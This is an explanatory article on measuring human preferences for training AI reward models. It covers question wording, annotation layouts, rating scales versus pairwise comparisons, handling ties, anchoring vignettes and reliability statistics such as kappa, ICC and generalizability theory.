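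Two rules for judging a drive can disagree. The first, called partial return, adds up the points so far. The second, called regret, measures how far the drive fell short of the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (points so far + best total from where the drive ends)

Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, so its best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. Drive 1 goes three moves the wrong way but picks up a coin. It has −2 points and is now eight moves from the destination, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5. Drive 2 goes three moves the right way. It has −3 points and is now two moves from the destination, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. Drive 2 is therefore better when judged by regret, even though Drive 1 has more points.

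The formula that reward models use for pairs of outputs works with either rule. If raters judge by points, Drive 1 leads by 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. If they judge by regret, it trails by 5, and the chance is 1 / (1 + e^5) = 0.007. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will therefore make the wrong inference from a sensible choice.

The researchers tried three interventions, each with randomly assigned groups:

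- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each drive's points or regret on the screen while answering "Which shows better behavior?" This was a proof of concept, since nobody knows such numbers for real tasks.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. They then answered a matching question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?"
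- **Changing only the question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to favour points. A third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to favour regret.

One follow-up experiment trained people in the delivery game and then tested them in a space game with different point values. A second varied only the question, in a delivery game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The random tunnels made it possible to distinguish regret from a third rule, change in expected return, which also counts good or bad luck. The question meant to favour that rule was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

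| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention/control) | Choices matching the rule (control → intervention) | Learned reward compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Points | 39/42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Points | 10/10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
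| Training, new game | Points | 10/10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% → 72.6% (not significant) | Better |
| Question only | Points | 9/9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% → 68.7% (not significant) | Better |
| Question only, tunnels | Expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% → 69.4% (not significant) | Better |
| Question only, tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% → 61.2% (not significant) | Mixed |

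The last column compares how often a reward function learned from each group's choices led to near-optimal driving.

Changing a few words raised the share of choices that matched the points rule by about ten percentage points. None of the other rewordings had a significant effect in the intended direction. The control groups already followed regret in at least about two thirds of their choices, which left less room for improvement. In the tunnel game, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted answers towards regret, which was not the intended target. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the original question experiment by a ranked-choice vote among themselves. Cognitive interviews with players might have shown how people would read the tunnel question.

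These results come from very few people. In the original question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 recruits for scoring too low on a comprehension survey or preferring a drive that ended at a sheep, so the findings describe people who understood the game well. The significance tests also treat the more than 400 choices in each group as independent, although they came from only nine people. One or two participants with unusual habits could account for part of the difference.

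The evidence on learned rewards is weaker still, because the researchers compared curves by eye and ran no significance test. In three of the four rows where the answers did not shift significantly, the learned reward still looked better than the control group's, and in the fourth the results were mixed. Closer conformity to the rule can't easily explain those improvements. The one clear failure, training on points, can be explained by the random sample, which had few comparisons in which one drive finishes early. The points rule needs such comparisons, and the rewards learned with it improved when the researchers added 50 artificial ones.

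Reading text is also very different from judging drives on a grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models concerns single outputs, for which the differences between these rules largely disappear. They expect their approach to be more useful for longer tasks. The experiment is a good reason to test the wording of questions about chatbot outputs, but it can't be used to predict how much a given change would matter.

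### The same tweets on five screens

An older experiment with many more raters did use text. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. They collected three labels per tweet in each layout, almost 45,000 in all, then trained versions of BERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, on the labels from each layout.

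| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
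| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The accuracy figures are balanced, meaning they average the model's success rates on tweets with the label and tweets without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The test set pooled labels from all five layouts.

The single screen produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Perhaps people stopped after ticking one box, or seeing both categories together made them distinguish more sharply between the two. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking about hate speech second on each tweet also lowered the share labelled as hate speech from 29.6% to 28.2%, and people who labelled offensive language in a second pass through the tweets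 found less of it than those who did so in the first. An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a larger order effect. Labellers marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

The models differed less than the labels did. Accuracy varied by about three percentage points for offensive language and two for hate speech, and models did no better when tested on labels from the layout they were trained on. But models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 between the models' predictions for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have arisen even if the layouts had been identical, because different people supplied each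 set of labels.

Kern and colleagues concluded that no layout was clearly best. A year later, Eckman and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that experiment, described its results more definitely, writing that separate screens had led to better models than the single screen on several metrics. In the table, accuracy was higher with separate screens, at least for the layout with hate speech first, but the area under the curve for hate speech was slightly higher with the single screen.

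These results need not conflict with FDA's view that moving from several items on a page to one per screen rarely matters, because the first two layouts differed in more than the number of screens. One gave people a list to tick, while the other made them consider each category separately, which changes the item itself. A developer who splits "helpful and harmless" into two questions makes the same kind of change, and must also decide which question comes first.

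Kern and colleagues suggest deliberately varying the layout within a dataset, so that no single design influences all the labels. Clinical researchers usually give every patient the same form so they can compare patients' scores. Variation makes more sense for layout, whose effects a reward model shouldn't learn, than for wording that changes what the question means.

NVIDIA's team found almost no preference for the first of the two outputs in a comparison, which is reassuring, but the order of the questions and of the comparisons in a session can still matter.

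### When raters know that they are training an AI

Raters also answer differently depending on what they think their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares; if not, neither gets anything. Refusing a low offer therefore costs money but punishes unfairness. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums ranged from $1 to $6.

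The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals. Those participants changed their behaviour so that the AI would learn to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from its training. The change persisted when the researchers later invited them back and said that their choices would no longer train anything.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments on whether such behaviour was calculated. Participants who were training an AI could earn more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. They rejected these offers instead, which suggests that they were acting more on intuition than on a plan to maximise their earnings.

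Choosing between two outputs doesn't cost a rater money, so the effect may be a different size for raters. But paid raters normally know they are working on AI, and some may choose as teachers rather than as users. The sentence that explains the job to raters is therefore part of the instrument, and a developer could test it by giving some raters, chosen at random, a different but honest explanation. The effect is harder to measure by giving the same rater both explanations in turn, because it persists and habits from the first task may carry into the second.

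### Better measurement or manufactured agreement?

If developers can word questions so that answers fit their algorithm's assumptions, they may be measuring people's views more accurately, but they may also be leading people to confirm those assumptions.

Changing a question's wording can be defended as better measurement, because any wording affects the answers. Even "Which path do you prefer?" does so, since its vagueness lets each person choose a different standard. When the National Cancer Institute asks about fatigue "at its worst" in the last 7 days, it steers patients away from reporting their average fatigue, which is accepted because it wants to know the worst. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say that they are trying to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. They suggest collecting separate datasets under different questions, since each can reveal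 something that the other misses. For example, judging a lottery by results shows that winning is better than losing, while judging it by decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

The training experiment gives the clearest evidence that agreement can be manufactured. The researchers asked participants afterward how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained on points averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Yet about 75% of choices in each group matched the taught rule. The points group had learned to apply a rule they had real doubts about, and a reward model would have no way to detect those doubts. A developer who picks a question because its answers fit the formula can't cite that fit as evidence that the formula describes people. Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that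 collecting feedback may change how people behave as well as how they answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if someone prefers output A in 75% of contexts because different contexts bring different legitimate considerations to mind, the variation may reflect a real but weak preference. But if the answer changes with the order of the outputs or with rewording that keeps the meaning the same, the model should not learn from the change. To find such cases, they propose asking the same person equivalent questions in different words.

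"Immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are not equivalent, though, so people can answer questions about them differently without being inconsistent. The new wording creates a new measure in FDA's sense, which is better only if it measures what the developer wants to know. For the job-seeker, "Which output would leave this person better off in a month?" improves on "Which output do you prefer?" if the developer wants to measure the user's benefit, but it is a poor substitute if the developer wants to know what people like, even if the answers fit the training formula well.

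Developers who decide what they want to measure (the construct) before looking for a question that captures it are following the practice of clinical researchers. If they instead start from the algorithm and reword the question until the answers suit it, they need some independent evidence that the result is an improvement. For advice about losing a job, they might check later whether the person claimed the benefit in time.

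## Ratings, comparisons and the labels on a scale

After choosing a question, a developer has to decide which answers raters can give. If the question is "How helpful is this output?" and the scale runs from 1 to 5, each rater has to work out what counts as a 4. A scale anchor is the wording that defines a point on the scale, such as "Severe" on a nausea item or "mostly helpful" next to a 4.

FDA says that answer options should not overlap, and that neighbouring options should reflect true gradations of the construct among the target patients. "Once or twice a week" and "twice a week or more" overlap, because a patient who vomited twice in a week could tick either. Many patients couldn't say whether "fairly tired" or "quite tired" is worse. The wording should also be clear and concrete, and cognitive interviews can show whether people easily find an option that matches their experience.

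The wording of a scale can be too concrete. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a paper on surveys that language models answer, describes the bottom of a satisfaction scale as being angry, finding that "nothing worked right" and regretting having used the product. Someone who was angry at a product that worked has no obvious rating to choose. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, note that highly concrete questions about big concepts often make measurements more reliable but not more valid.

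### Lines and hundred-point scales

On a visual analogue scale, a person marks a point on a line instead of picking a word or number. The FDA generally advises against these scales because staff can't administer them over the phone, the line's length may vary between screens, and more answers are missing or incomplete. It suggests scales that use words, or numbers such as 0 to 10.

In PRISM, a public dataset from 2023, people rated the outputs of 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They also used visual analogue scales from 0 to 100 to rate how important eight qualities of an AI were to them. FDA's point about telephones hardly matters for a web survey, but it would be hard to show that output ratings of 62 and 63 reflect different levels of quality.

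The importance ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report an average of 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality. Of the 1,396 people included, 33 gave the same number to all seven qualities in the analysis. To compare priorities, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided by that person's spread. This removes each person's habits in using the scale, but also the absolute level, so someone who cares a lot about everything can end up with the same profile as someone who cares about very little.

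The range of a rating scale can affect how closely raters agree, even when the criteria stay fixed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and language models scored the same material on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the human and model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale.

### The labels in current datasets

NVIDIA's raters score each of two outputs from 1 to 5 before comparing them. In the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published with HelpSteer3-Preference, the helpfulness labels are "Not helpful", "Slightly helpful", "Partially helpful", "Mostly helpful" and "Perfectly helpful", each with a short description. An output rated 4 has some room for improvement, while one rated 3 misses the overall goal of the request in some way. The labels for complexity of language are more concrete. A 1 means children under six could understand the output, and a 5 means the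 reader needs deep expertise, typically from postgraduate study.

The labels for comparisons are less clear. NVIDIA ties them to the difference between the two helpfulness scores:

- "Slightly better": a difference of at most 1.
- "Better": a difference of 1 or 2.
- "Much better": a difference of at least 2.

The options overlap because a difference of 1 fits the first two labels and a difference of 2 fits the last two. The written descriptions settle only some cases. Raters should choose "better" when one output is "significantly clearer" and "much better" when there are "major differences in readability", but both phrases could easily describe the same pair.

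The team also changed some labels when it trained a language model to imitate the raters. The raters had seen a 2 labeled "Slightly helpful", but the model's instructions described it as "Borderline Unhelpful", which sounds worse.

Other researchers use fewer options. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had computer science students judge chatbot outputs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts judge Chinese paintings.

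| Comparison scale | Strength labels | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Slightly better, better, much better | No option | "Neither response is valid" |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | A little better, much better | "No difference" | No separate option |
| Zhao and colleagues | None (A wins or B wins) | "Tie" | No separate option |

### What comparisons leave out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change its prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, shows that this constant can differ from one prompt to the next without changing any predicted choice. Suppose a reward model gives 3 to some advice about losing a job and 5 to a poem about autumn. The scores don't show that the poem is the better output, because raters never compared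 the two.

Comparisons can't show that both outputs are bad. If one output gives the wrong deadline for claiming benefit and the other gives no deadline, one of them still ranks higher. NVIDIA's team removes the pairs that raters call invalid, so its reward model gets no training signal that both outputs failed. This does little harm when training only has to choose among outputs to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which is best. It matters a great deal when a developer wants to know whether the best output is good enough to show to anyone.

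Separate comparisons can also hide how raters differ. Imagine two groups of raters, each split into equal halves:

| | First half's ranking | Second half's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Informative, consoling, list | List, consoling, informative |
| Group 2 | Consoling, informative, list | List, informative, consoling |

If each rater judges only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both groups. But everyone in Group 1 ranks the consoling output second, and everyone in Group 2 ranks the informative one second. A developer looking for a compromise would need to know this, and could find out by asking each rater to rank all three outputs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary.

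Some combinations of choices don't fit any set of scores. A rater might prefer the informative output to the consoling one for its accuracy, the consoling one to the list for its warmth, and the list to the informative one for its practicality. Such inconsistencies were rare among the painting experts, occurring in 0.10% to 4.47% of each expert's sets of three. They may be more common when raters choose the "better" of two long outputs without a definition of "better".

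### What ratings bring in

A rating records an output's absolute quality, so a rater can give two bad outputs a 1 each. But it also reflects how severe the rater is. Suppose the list of actions has a true quality of 4 and the informative output has a true quality of 3. A severe rater takes one point off both, and a lenient rater adds one to both.

| | List of actions | Informative output | Difference |
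|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Severe rater | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lenient rater | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Each rater puts the list ahead by one point. Severity cancels within a rater's own answers for the same reason that the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Now suppose that, to save money, the developer has the severe rater score only the list and the lenient rater score only the informative output. The list gets 3, the informative output gets 4, and the worse output wins. In general,

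difference in ratings = difference in quality + difference in severity

which here is 1 + (−2) = −1. If both raters score both outputs, the averages are 4 and 3 and the order is right. The level is right only because these two raters happen to be equally far off in opposite directions. Statistical models can estimate and remove severity when raters' assignments overlap.

A rater's severity cancels out only if it is constant. Some raters give mostly 1s and 5s, while others rarely leave the middle of the scale. If a rater gives both outputs a 3, subtracting that rater's average can't recover any difference between them.

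Graded comparisons have part of the same problem. A rater's severity can't change which output they prefer, but raters can differ over how large a gap counts as "much better". This may be why one of NVIDIA's two contractors reported stronger preferences than the other.

### Experiments that used both formats

The painting study shows most clearly how differently people use a scale. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 works, with separate panels of five for flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs on those qualities.

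The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues had given them written descriptions of every level, along with example paintings for each that stayed available in a side panel. Even with these good anchors, the experts evidently used the scale differently. Some of the spread in averages may reflect the paintings themselves, since the three panels saw different ones, but each set contained a mix of good, medium and poor works. Differences in the paintings are also unlikely to explain such a large gap in the share of extreme scores.

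The experts agreed more when they compared pairs:

| Measure of agreement | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W, agreement between the experts' rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Fleiss' kappa, agreement on the same pairs beyond chance | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five experts gave the same answer | 42.4% | 28.7% |

For the last two rows, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs of paintings per type. The advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. However, the experts always judged the pairs after the ratings, so they already knew the paintings, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped. The pairs also took about 108 hours of the experts' time, compared with 7 for the ratings.

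Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage. They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, each with two outputs, and recruited 33 students. Two students judged each pair of outputs. Each student scored the outputs one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between them. Agreement between students (weighted kappa) was 0.38 when the researchers derived preferences from the scores and 0.40 when the students chose directly.

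The researchers asked these students about "quality" and deliberately left the term undefined, whereas the painting experts had definitions for five separate qualities. Comparisons can remove differences in how harshly people rate, but not differences in how they interpret the question, which may explain why comparisons helped the painting experts more.

Individual students were also inconsistent between formats. Their scores and direct choices gave the same result in 60% of cases and opposite winners in 12%. In the rest, only one format showed a preference. Weighted kappa between a student's two sets of answers was 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. That is possible, but no student repeated the same format, so the experiment can't show how often students would have changed their answers anyway. On the full data, a student's answers in the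 two formats agreed somewhat more than different students' answers in the same format.

Ratings and comparisons agreed more closely in NVIDIA's earlier dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two outputs and then compared them in the same task. The correlation between the difference in scores and the strength of preference was 0.90. Raters who have just scored two outputs may feel bound to choose consistently, so this figure probably overstates how well the formats agree when people use them separately. Even so, when two outputs had equal helpfulness scores, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons recorded differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to show.

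The same team trained reward models on each kind of answer and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two outputs higher. The best model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7, and one trained on ratings and then comparisons scored 93.7. These gaps are small, and NVIDIA's researchers have since stopped using RewardBench because top models were scoring close to the maximum and some of its questions gave away the answer. The results suggest that either format can be used to train a useful reward model.

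To get the most from the comparisons, the team multiplied the usual training penalty by the strength of the preference:

penalty = −m × log(probability the model gave to the rater's choice)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One "much better" therefore counts as much as three "slightly betters". This raised the score of a model trained only on comparisons from 91.5 to 92.7, so the labels evidently carry useful information. It doesn't show that raters see three equal steps.

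Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested a wider range of formats in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in 2026). The 360 participants gave feedback to a program that kept adjusting a news summary or the colours of a photo until they were satisfied. Each person used one of six screens to rate one version at a time, compare two, or rate or rank several in a list. People who rated one version at a time went through more rounds than people who compared two. Lists took longer per round, but ranking a list took no longer per item than comparing a pair.

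The researchers recommend a list in which people rank versions and also show how far apart they are. The evidence is stronger for photos than for text. They write that this list beat every other format on both tasks, judging by how much people seemed to value the results, but their table shows that for summaries it had no significant lead over the two simpler ranking lists, and comparing pairs did better. Because each participant used only one format, the study can't show whether the same person would answer differently in another.

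The painting study offers a way to combine the formats. Zhao and colleagues used the pairs to put the paintings in order, then fixed that order to the 1–5 scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, up to two each at levels 2, 3 and 4. If q is a painting's strength according to the pairs, its final score is

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−(aq + b)))

The researchers chose a and b so that the agreed paintings' scores were close to their average ratings. They calculated q by two methods, and the final scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the agreed paintings. A developer could do the same with chatbot outputs by collecting many comparisons and a much smaller set of careful ratings.

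### Ties and "I don't know"

A rater who can't pick a winner may have one of several reasons, and most formats don't distinguish between them.

| What the rater thinks | Forced choice | A wins, tie, B wins | NVIDIA's scale | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs are excellent | Arbitrary winner | Tie | Shorter one is "slightly better" | 5 and 5 |
| Both are useless | Arbitrary winner | Tie | "Neither response is valid" | 1 and 1 |
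| "I don't know enough to judge" | Guess | Tie or guess | No matching option | Guess |

NVIDIA left out ties to keep raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. The 45.5% figure supports this decision, since raters often found a difference between outputs with equal scores. The painting study also supports it, because experts' use of ties ranged from none to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who used ties more tended to agree less with the rest of their panel.

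But people who can't mark a tie may choose "I don't know" instead. In the study by Ou and colleagues, every screen had that option, and people who had to rank a list without ties used it more often than people who could rank two versions equally. Some of those answers probably meant "these are the same".

NVIDIA's rule for breaking ties may also affect what a reward model learns. Suppose three raters each think that two outputs are equally good. If each picks a "slightly better" output at random, all three will agree only a quarter of the time. Otherwise their answers average out to a label of 0, and the team leaves pairs with that label out of reward model training. But NVIDIA instructs raters to prefer the shorter of two tied outputs. If all three do so, they will agree perfectly despite having no preference, and the pair will be used to train the reward model to favor the shorter output.

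Developers can instead record ties and use a formula that expects them. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on generating videos, reports that the standard Bradley-Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable differences in reward, while a version with ties keeps their scores close together. Zhao and colleagues used a similar extension by the statistician Roger Davidson:

P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + ν e^((a + b)/2))

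P(tie) = ν e^((a + b)/2) / (e^a + e^b + ν e^((a + b)/2))

The number ν sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the ordinary formula. With ν = 1, two equal outputs tie a third of the time. If output A scores two points higher than B, A wins 67% of the time, B wins 9%, and 24% are ties. Training on a recorded tie therefore moves the reward model's two scores closer together.

A formula for handling ties can't distinguish two excellent outputs from two useless ones, so the developer needs a second item about absolute quality, such as "Is either output good enough to send?" Raters who don't know the subject need a separate button to say so, because their uncertainty comes from their lack of knowledge, not from the outputs.

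### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can measure how differently people use a scale, rather than rely on better labels to make everyone use it alike. King and colleagues illustrate the problem with an observation by the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but its people also reported the most illness. People in Bihar had poor medical care and shorter lives but reported some of the least illness, so the answers taken at face value would make Bihar the healthier state.

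An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, which everyone rates on the same scale that they use for themselves. The method has four steps:

1. The researcher writes several vignettes, usually five to seven, that describe clearly different levels of the construct.
2. Each person rates themselves, and then rates the people in the vignettes in random order.
3. The researcher finds where each person's rating of themselves falls among their own ratings of the vignettes.
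4. The researcher compares people by these positions instead of by their original answers.

King and colleagues wrote one set of vignettes for a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The options run from 1 ("No say at all") to 5 ("Unlimited say"). Everyone in the vignettes lacks clean drinking water. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Jane could vote for a party that promises to help, but thinks it is sure to lose. Alison supports a candidate who has made the same promise and seems likely to win.

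Suppose two people both give themselves a 3, "Some say":

| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between Jane and Alison |
| Second person | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Level with Moses |

The second person uses the same words as the first to describe how much say they have, but has as little say as someone who can't vote. If someone rates the vignettes out of order, such as by rating Moses above Alison, their position may be unclear.

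For AI feedback, the vignettes could be fixed outputs that every rater scores. If the severe and lenient raters from the earlier example score three fixed outputs with true qualities of 2, 3 and 4, the severe rater gives them 1, 2 and 3, and the lenient rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The severe rater's 3 for the list of actions matches their score for the best fixed output, while the lenient rater's 4 for the informative output matches their score for the middle one. This puts the list ahead again, which is the correct order, even though no rater scored both the list and the informative output.

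The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the scale the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. It fails if someone would need more say to choose "A lot of say" for themselves than for Alison. This should be less of a problem with AI, because raters judge the fixed outputs and the new ones from the same position. It could still fail if they recognise the fixed outputs as a test and take more care, or if they rate more harshly as the day goes on.

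The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of the construct in a given vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some people think Jane's story is about elections and others think it is about personal connections. This assumption is harder to meet for AI outputs. If half the raters want consolation and half want information, they won't agree on which fixed output is best, and a correction for severity would treat their differing tastes as different uses of the scale. Fixed outputs are therefore better suited to narrow qualities, such as whether advice about benefits is complete, than to overall preference. Even in health surveys, Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) considered it unclear whether vignettes worked as intended, so a developer should test both assumptions before relying on them.

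Nobody appears to have published a study that uses anchoring vignettes to correct the human feedback that trains AI. The example paintings in the study by Zhao and colleagues come close, but the researchers told the experts which level each example stood for. Telling them teaches the scale but doesn't measure how differently they use it. To measure that, the researchers would have had to hide the levels and ask every expert to score the examples.

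The extra work would be moderate. Asking each of NVIDIA's 6,400 raters to rate five fixed outputs would have added about 32,000 ratings. The project's published labels are based on more than 120,000 comparisons, each of which came with ratings of both outputs. King and colleagues also provide a statistical model that reduces the work of collecting vignette answers.

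## Reliability: whether repeated judgements agree

Anchoring vignettes can correct for a rater who is always severe, but not for one whose severity changes from day to day. To measure that variation, researchers have to ask the rater to judge the same item again.

In a test-retest study, patients whose health has not changed fill in the same questionnaire twice. Intra-rater reliability is how closely a clinician's scores agree when they score the same scan or video again. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different clinicians agree when they score it independently. For human feedback, test-retest and intra-rater reliability are the same. In both, a rater who preferred the list of actions for the person who lost their job sees the same two outputs a few days later and chooses again.

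The interval between repeated judgements is easier to choose for AI feedback than in medicine. A patient's fatigue may lift within two weeks, so a different score could reflect a real change, whereas a stored AI output stays the same. The interval only has to be long enough for raters to forget their answers and short enough that their views haven't changed.

When developers report reliability at all, they usually report agreement between raters. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) point out that intra-rater reliability has received little attention by comparison. This matters because two raters who disagree may want different things, or one of them may have picked almost at random, and the simplest way to tell which is to ask each of them the same question again.

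### From agreement to a reliability coefficient

For choices, the usual statistic is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each choose either side half the time, they agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, and reaching COSMIN's minimum of 0.70 takes 85% agreement. The required agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each call 90% of outputs safe, they agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, so even 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

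For scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²(outputs) / (σ²(outputs) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error))

Here σ² stands for variance, and the terms are the variance from differences in quality between outputs, from differences in severity between raters, and from everything else. Another version leaves out σ²(raters) because it measures only whether raters score the outputs the same way relative to each other. If one rater always scores exactly 20 points higher than another, the coefficient is perfect under that version and lower under the full formula.

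Neither statistic shows how far off a single score might be. The standard error of measurement (SEM) does, and the smallest detectable change follows from it:

SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The formula includes √2 because both scores being compared contain error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. On a 100-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.60, the SEM is 25 × √0.40 = 15.8, and the smallest detectable change is about 44 points. If a rater gives 50 to an old model's advice and 80 to a new model's, the 30-point rise could easily be measurement error.

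The reliability of 0.60 is only an illustration, but a standard deviation of 25 is realistic. In PRISM, raters scored up to four responses to the same prompt, and Chen and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores in a conversation typically differed by 52 points. A standard deviation of 25 would produce about that difference.

Averages are much more precise than single ratings. With n independent ratings on each side, the smallest detectable difference shrinks by a factor of √n, so 100 ratings of each model reduce it from 44 points to about 4. Judging whether users would care about 4 points requires the minimal important change.

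### Where the error comes from

A single reliability figure lumps all error together. Generalizability theory, which Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, apply to essay marking, separates it by source. A generalizability study estimates how much the scores vary because of the raters, the items and the occasion. A decision study then uses those estimates to calculate how reliable the scores would be with more of each. In simplified form,

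reliability = O / (O + R/r + I/i + T/t + E/(r × i × t))

where O is the variance between outputs, and R, I and T are the error variances due to raters, items and occasions. E is what remains, including passing influences on one rater, and r, i and t are the numbers of raters, items and occasions.

Suppose the variance on the 100-point scale, 25² = 625, consists of 375 from the outputs, 150 from lasting differences between raters and 100 from passing influences such as a lapse of attention. With one item, and no influence that shifts everyone's scores on a given day, the developer could collect four ratings in two ways:

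| Design | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 150 + 100 = 250 | 0.60 |
| One rater, four times | 150 + 25 = 175 | 0.68 |
| Four raters, once each | 37.5 + 25 = 62.5 | 0.86 |

Asking the same rater again averages out only their passing lapses, while asking new raters averages out severity and taste as well. When each rating comes from a new rater and the errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the result directly:

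reliability of k ratings = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of one rating. With r₁ = 0.40, roughly the agreement among the students who compared outputs from Anthropic's dataset, four raters per pair would reach 0.73. But if raters' tastes differ, the average of four is a steadier estimate of what the group likes, and not necessarily a better guide to what any one of them likes.

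Ratings by experts can still have low reliability. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 specialists who had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to align their scoring. Across all the items, their generalizability coefficient was 0.114. The ratings were meant to compare teachers, so differences between a teacher's own lessons counted as error, as did differences between raters. Reaching 0.70 would take about 19 ratings with unrelated errors. A developer who wants to compare models faces a similar problem, because a model that writes well about severance pay may write badly about pensions. The developer can reduce that error by collecting ratings on more prompts, but not by adding raters for the same output.

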